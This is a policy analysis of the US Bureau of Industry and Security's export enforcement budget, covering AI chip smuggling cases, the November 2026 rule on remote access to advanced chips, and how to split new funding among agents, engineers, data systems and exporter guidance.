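Other cases suggest that the problem is wider. In February 2026 Peters told Congress about recent arrests and indictments for smuggling AI chips in Texas and Florida. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List in November 2026 over suspected diversion to China. The listing was an administrative step and does not establish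 guilt.

Estimates of the total are much vaguer. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the Justice Department's actions had revealed smuggling worth "billions of dollars", which is hardly more precise than the indictment. The Information's page for *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* also shows a headline for a separate article, which refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Those sales may not have been diversion, since Nvidia could lawfully sell some chips there. If $7 billion of chips were diverted in a year, the 2026 budget would equal about $17 per $1,000 of diverted chips. If the figure were $500 million, it would equal $244 per $1,000. The available evidence does not rule out either figure.

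### What the rule of November 2026 adds

A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country instead of smuggling chips, and for years this was generally legal. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

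In June 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence anywhere outside the United States if they are destined for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). The requirement covers sales to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad, but not chips that the company rents from someone else.

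The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026), but BIS has to enforce it.

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A large AI data centre can contain many times that number.

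Several details make the rule harder to police than a ban on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two linked sites. The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips after the original sale, even if the current owner had no part in that sale. It covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

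Suppose a company in Thailand buys 2,000 H200s to serve local hospitals, then two years later rents half of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The rental doesn't move any chips, so customs officers see no shipment, and an Export Control Officer who visited the building would find all the chips there. To find a violation, an agent would need to know who the customer was, who owned it, how much computing power it was using and what the people who transferred the chips knew.

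Annual sales are therefore a less adequate measure of the enforcement workload, because the rule can also cover chips sold in earlier years. Nvidia has sold about $628 billion of data centre equipment since the end of January 2023. Much of it is in the United States and some of it is not controlled, but a controlled chip abroad can fall under the rule if its use later changes. The 2026 enforcement budget equals about 19 cents per $1,000 of those sales.

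The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of concerns about diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report those sales. More trade will therefore count as licensed, and the ratio of Export Enforcement's spending to licensed trade could fall even if chip sales do not grow. Enforcement might still improve, because the applications and reports will give BIS new records.

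Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. The public can comment until 19 January. BIS is taking on the first applications while its budget remains at the 2026 rate.

### Comparisons that officials and analysts have made

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, this means at least 100 times its present size. A budget 100 times larger would be $12.2 billion, more than the House bill would provide for the entire Commerce Department. Kessler was presumably speaking loosely, since he was asking for about two and a half times the 2026 budget. He related the need to the number of cases and the importance of the technology, not to the value of trade.

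Dorsey, writing for the Heritage Foundation, correctly calculated that licence applications were worth more than 1,000 times the BIS budget; the ratio for 2023 was about 1,150. It is this large mainly because Dorsey counted applications rather than shipments. Goods shipped under licence were worth only about 45 times the same budget.

The best-known comparison with weapons came from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who told a defence forum in December 2023 that her export control budget of about $200 million was like the cost of a few fighter jets. An F-35A costs very roughly $80 million to $100 million, so $191 million would buy about two, the 2026 budget two or three, and the $450 million requested for 2027 four or five.

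The fighter comparison is arithmetically correct and shows that BIS is small by the standards of national security spending. Congress could double the bureau's budget with little effect on the defence budget. But the price of a jet does not indicate what an extra agent would achieve. To choose between jets and agents, Congress would need to compare how much security the next $100 million would buy in each case.

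### Why a ratio does not give a right level of spending

A falling ratio is a good reason to ask whether enforcement has kept up, but it is a poor formula for a budget because the result depends on the base year. If Nvidia's data centre sales continue at about $430 billion a year, restoring Export Enforcement's ratio from fiscal 2025 would take $224 million. Restoring the 2024 ratio would take about $321 million, and the 2023 ratio about $777 million. These figures match each fiscal year with the Nvidia year ending the following January. The administration's request of $301 million is more than enough by the 2025 ratio and far too little by the 2023 ratio. There is no particular reason to think that BIS had the right amount of money in any of these years.

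The dollar value of trade is also a weak measure of the work needed to police it. American companies made 181,114 shipments of military equipment under BIS jurisdiction in fiscal 2023, worth about $44,000 each on average. At that average, $1 billion of trade involves about 22,600 shipments. If a rack of AI servers costs $3 million, $1 billion buys only about 330 racks. Checking the paperwork for the racks should be much easier, although each mistake would be far more serious.

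The number of buyers matters for the same reason. Two direct customers provided almost $78 billion, or 36 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. If sales to those two companies doubled, BIS might have little extra to investigate, whereas an extra $1 billion spread across hundreds of new companies in South-East Asia could create much more work. The ratio also depends on prices. If Nvidia charged twice as much for the same chips, it would halve even though BIS had no extra shipments to check.

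Some kinds of controlled semiconductor trade are also easier to hide than others. A smuggler can carry a few processors in a suitcase or relabel a crate of servers, whereas a large chipmaking machine needs specialist installation and regular servicing. Remote access to chips is even harder to detect, because the evidence consists of contracts, payments and computer logs. Each dollar spent on enforcement will catch fewer violations where hiding is easy. That may justify spending more, or a different kind of control may work better.

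The harm that each diverted chip does matters most, and it has little to do with the chip's price. A thousand chips in a weapons laboratory might do more harm than ten thousand used to recommend videos. The harm also depends on what the buyer would have done otherwise. Stopping a smuggler would delay a Chinese company less if it could rent similar chips legally or buy Chinese ones.

A better test is how much diversion the extra money would have to prevent to be worth its cost. The 2027 request would add $179 million a year to Export Enforcement. Suppose that smugglers divert $2.5 billion of chips a year and that each dollar's worth does a dollar of harm to American security. The new money would then need to prevent about 7 per cent of the smuggling. If the harm were only ten cents per dollar, the money would need to prevent 72 per cent, which is implausible. If the harm were $5 per dollar,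 less than 2 per cent would be enough.

The calculation leaves out the guns, aircraft parts and other goods that the same agents pursue, so it somewhat understates the benefit. It also depends on guesses about the amount of smuggling, the harm it does and how much of it a larger force would prevent. BIS could narrow the guesses about the amount of smuggling and the effect of a larger force by publishing the results of its end-use checks. Estimating the harm requires a judgement about China's military and AI programmes, which trade statistics can't supply.

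## How the money should be divided between agents, engineers, data systems and guidance

BIS has too few agents for the leads it already has, so most of any budget increase should probably pay for more agents. But agents depend on engineers' rulings and analysts' leads, and the 2027 plan provides too little for either. About 220 new agents, with more engineers and better data systems, would probably achieve more than the 290 requested. Help for exporters has shrunk mainly because of how leaders run the bureau, and a larger budget would not change that.

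### The case for agents

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" because its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Only an agent can serve a search warrant or arrest a suspect, and a lead is of little use if nobody follows it up. In mid-2025, BIS had 19 leads per agent, on top of its open cases.

CSIS's 2022 report *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* supports his view, although it argued mainly for better computers. It found that the bureau's analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than its staff could inspect. Better software would find still more, so CSIS recommended 48 extra enforcement positions alongside the technology.

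Kessler's remark is about the size of the unit, though, and is little help in deciding how to divide a limited sum. The 2027 request would give 71 per cent of the increase to agents, overseas officers and their support staff, and 5 per cent to engineers.

### Engineers and licence determinations

Sending a server to China is not always illegal, so a prosecutor has to show that the server in a case needed a licence when it was shipped. An engineer in Export Administration makes this finding, called a licence determination. The engineer compares the performance of the server's chips with the limits in the control rules, then checks the destination, the buyer and whether any exception applied.

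An agent uses the determination to apply for a warrant, and prosecutors use it to file charges. The engineer may later have to defend the determination in court as a technical witness. An early determination can also save work, because the agent may be able to drop the case if the item needed no licence.

Neither of the administration's requests included enough engineers to keep the mid-2025 ratio of engineers to agents, as the table shows.

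| | Agents | Engineers | Agents per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 150 | 33 | 4.5 |
| 2026 request | 343 | 52 | 6.6 |
| 2027 request | 484 | 71 | 6.8 |
| Senate draft for 2027, if it funds no engineers | 484 | 33 | 14.7 |

The last two rows assume that BIS filled the agent jobs that Congress funded in 2026 and added no engineers that year. Keeping the mid-2025 ratio would take about 74 new engineers in 2027 instead of 38 and cost about $11 million more.

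Open cases may be a better measure of the engineers' workload than the number of agents. In mid-2025 there were about 105 open cases for each engineer. If 484 agents had ten cases each, the load would fall to about 68 for each of 71 engineers. But agents with fewer cases should finish them sooner and ask for rulings more often, and BIS expected enforcement actions to increase with the number of agents. The engineers also serve the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The Senate draft looks poor on either measure, since 33 engineers would have about 147 cases each.

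Congress may make it easier to recruit specialists. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 7003, which would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the competitive civil service and pay them at senior rates. The Congressional Budget Office's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) estimates that each expert would cost about $390,000 a year. That is 27 per cent more than the cost of an engineer in the 2027 request, but BIS may have to pay it to attract people who could work for a chipmaker. The bill provides no money, so BIS would have to fund the experts from the same appropriation as its agents.

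### Data systems

Companies apply for licences through an ageing computer system called SNAP-R, and agents manage their cases in another called IMS-R. In its 2025 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that both were "buckling" under the workload and asked for $3.5 million to start replacing them. Export Enforcement would have received $1.74 million of this, Export Administration $1.64 million, and Management and Policy Coordination $0.12 million.

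The money would have paid for a design team, a list of what users needed and a common data structure, as the start of a project lasting several years, but it would not have bought two new systems. BIS supported the request by saying that licence applications had increased by over 250 per cent since 2006. By its own figures, the increase was 157 per cent, from 14,966 to 38,398.

A separate request for $4 million would have paid for data analysis, including contracts with the National Security Agency and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. BIS said a typical search for suspicious companies and their shipments took 59 hours, and that the new tools would cut this to about two. If an analyst has to work for all 59 hours, they can do about 30 searches a year, compared with about 900 at two hours each. The gain would be smaller if analysts spend much of that time waiting for the computer.

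BIS proposed to offset most of both increases by cutting computing and telecoms contracts, leaving a net increase of $2.2 million. Congress then froze the bureau's appropriation.

BIS still bought some new tools. *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a contract with the software company Palantir worth up to $9.5 million from October 2024 to October 2026. BIS added about $3.0 million to the contract between April 2025 and January 2026. Palantir's software can link records that refer to the same company under different names and map the connections between companies.

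That makes CSIS's 2022 account of the bureau's technology partly out of date. CSIS interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials, who described databases that crashed so often that running the same search twice could give different results. Analysts worked mainly with Google and Excel. One interviewee said enforcement officers spent 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it.

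CSIS estimated that modern tools could make analysts five to ten times as productive, for about $25 million a year over five years. In one of its examples, a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe shared a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. Software could flag the match for a person to investigate.

The estimate of five to ten times is a forecast, not the result of a trial at BIS. Reversing the 80–20 split would allow four times as much analysis, so the rest of the gain would have to come from faster or better analysis. But even a doubling would be valuable. Officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries could set up a shell company in days, while the US government could take years to expose it.

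Better data would also help officials review licence applications. GAO found that information about applications was spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that reviewers at other agencies could not easily access all of it. They could therefore approve a sale without seeing a warning that another part of the government already had.

Members of both parties have taken up the problem. In May 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked BIS which data tools it used, what it planned to buy and who was in charge of modernisation (Banks (2026)). The next month Representative Jason Crow, a Democrat, proposed replacing the bureau's main systems with a single one, in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). The amendment says the under secretary "should" make the improvements it lists, which is weaker than requiring them.

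### Licensing and guidance

Guidance can prevent violations. Suppose a small distributor receives an order for AI servers from a new company in Malaysia. If BIS has taught the distributor the warning signs, the distributor may refuse the order and report the buyer, which gives an agent a lead. According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, Axelrod, the former head of enforcement, told a panel that he "would much rather" help companies comply than penalise them, because by the time a penalty is imposed, the harm to national security has already happened. His office also worked with the Treasury on standard terms that banks could use to report suspected export violations.

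Many companies need guidance because the controls usually still apply to an item when foreign companies trade it entirely outside the United States (Timura and Toussaint, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, 2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, so companies will also need to know which uses qualify.

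The law firm Sheppard Mullin complained in June 2026 that the bureau's case for its 2027 budget did not address licensing, outreach or guidance. It saw no plan to reduce the licence backlog, and cited reports that BIS had told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. The firm sells compliance advice and so has an interest in worrying exporters, but others have made similar complaints. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a CSIS analysis from November, described the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposed four steps to keep compliance manageable.

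William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the bureau's leaders had told staff not to keep in contact with companies, had cut back training and had failed to schedule the annual conference at which exporters learn about new rules. He thought this would also weaken enforcement, because companies know who is trying to buy their products illegally and understand new technology before the government does.

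The administration proposes, in the 2026 submission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to require fewer licences and move staff to the riskiest sales. Kessler told Congress that before 2025 the bureau had been "rubber-stamping" licences, even for sensitive technology. In the 2027 request, quoted by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS promised "unmistakable" deterrence.

BIS took an average of 62 days to review an export licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, although it processed about 20 per cent fewer applications than its average for 2019 to 2023. More than half of the semiconductor companies that answered a CSIS survey reported average reviews of over 180 days, twice the legal limit of 90, though companies with the worst delays may have been more likely to answer. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that exporters also find it harder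 to learn where their applications stand. Closer scrutiny of sensitive exports is reasonable, and the paper accepts that they need rigorous review. Guidance does little to stop people who break the law deliberately.

More licensing staff might not shorten the wait. According to Reinsch, Under Secretary Kessler has to review every application personally. If so, extra staff would mostly lengthen the queue for his approval. Kessler could delegate routine cases and let staff talk to exporters again without a larger budget.

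### Senator Warren's demand for information

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also blames the bureau's leaders. In a letter to Kessler dated 17 July 2026, she used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to demand licensing records and internal documents (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) presented the demand as a response to the administration's "failure to enforce" controls on AI chips. None of her six requests concerned the budget, agents or staffing.

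Warren was concerned about a gap in the rules. Huawei had used a front company to order possibly millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that such chips needed a licence unless the factories had done certain checks. Warren argued that this presumption relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another Biden rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

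If she was right, hiring agents would not have solved the problem, because an agent cannot build a case for exporting without a licence if no licence was required. Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal, but Warren said he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and gave some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

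Warren did ask about resources in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler on 29 July, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked how many people had left BIS since January 2025, how many it had replaced and whether staff shortages explained the slower licensing. She wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff, but the fall at BIS in 2025 was probably closer to 7 per cent. She treated the losses as a failure of leadership and did not call for a larger appropriation.

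Her best evidence that money was not the only problem comes from the Entity List. When she wrote, BIS had added no one to the list since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She cited reports that it had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If the reports are accurate, officials had already identified these companies, so more agents or better software would not have put them on the list.

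### A different division of the 2027 increase

The table shows another way to divide the same money. It uses the average cost of a new enforcement position, $484,000, and of a new engineer, $308,000. The amount for data systems is CSIS's 2022 estimate, not adjusted for inflation. The number of guidance staff, ten, is an assumption, and each is costed at $340,000, the 2024 average for Export Administration.

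| Use | 2027 request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| New agents | 290 | 218 |
| New engineers | 38 | 59 |
| Data systems | No increase itemised | $25 million a year |
| New guidance staff | None itemised | 10 |

The alternative would still more than double the number of agents, from about 194 to 412, and would restore the mid-2025 ratio of engineers to agents. But it would mean hiring 72 fewer agents, which is a poor trade if the data project fails or if the guidance staff are not allowed to speak to exporters. Congress could reduce the risk by releasing the data money in stages, as BIS shows that each part works.

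In the first year, BIS might be able to start replacing its old systems without giving up any agents, because it could not hire fast enough to spend the whole increase on staff. Even if the full $450 million arrived on 1 April and every recruit started that day, BIS would get about 198 fewer years of work than the administration budgeted for. That would leave about $47 million in pay and benefits unspent, nearly twice what CSIS proposed to spend on data each year. BIS could spend part of that money on the systems while it recruits, if Congress allows this in the statement accompanying the act.
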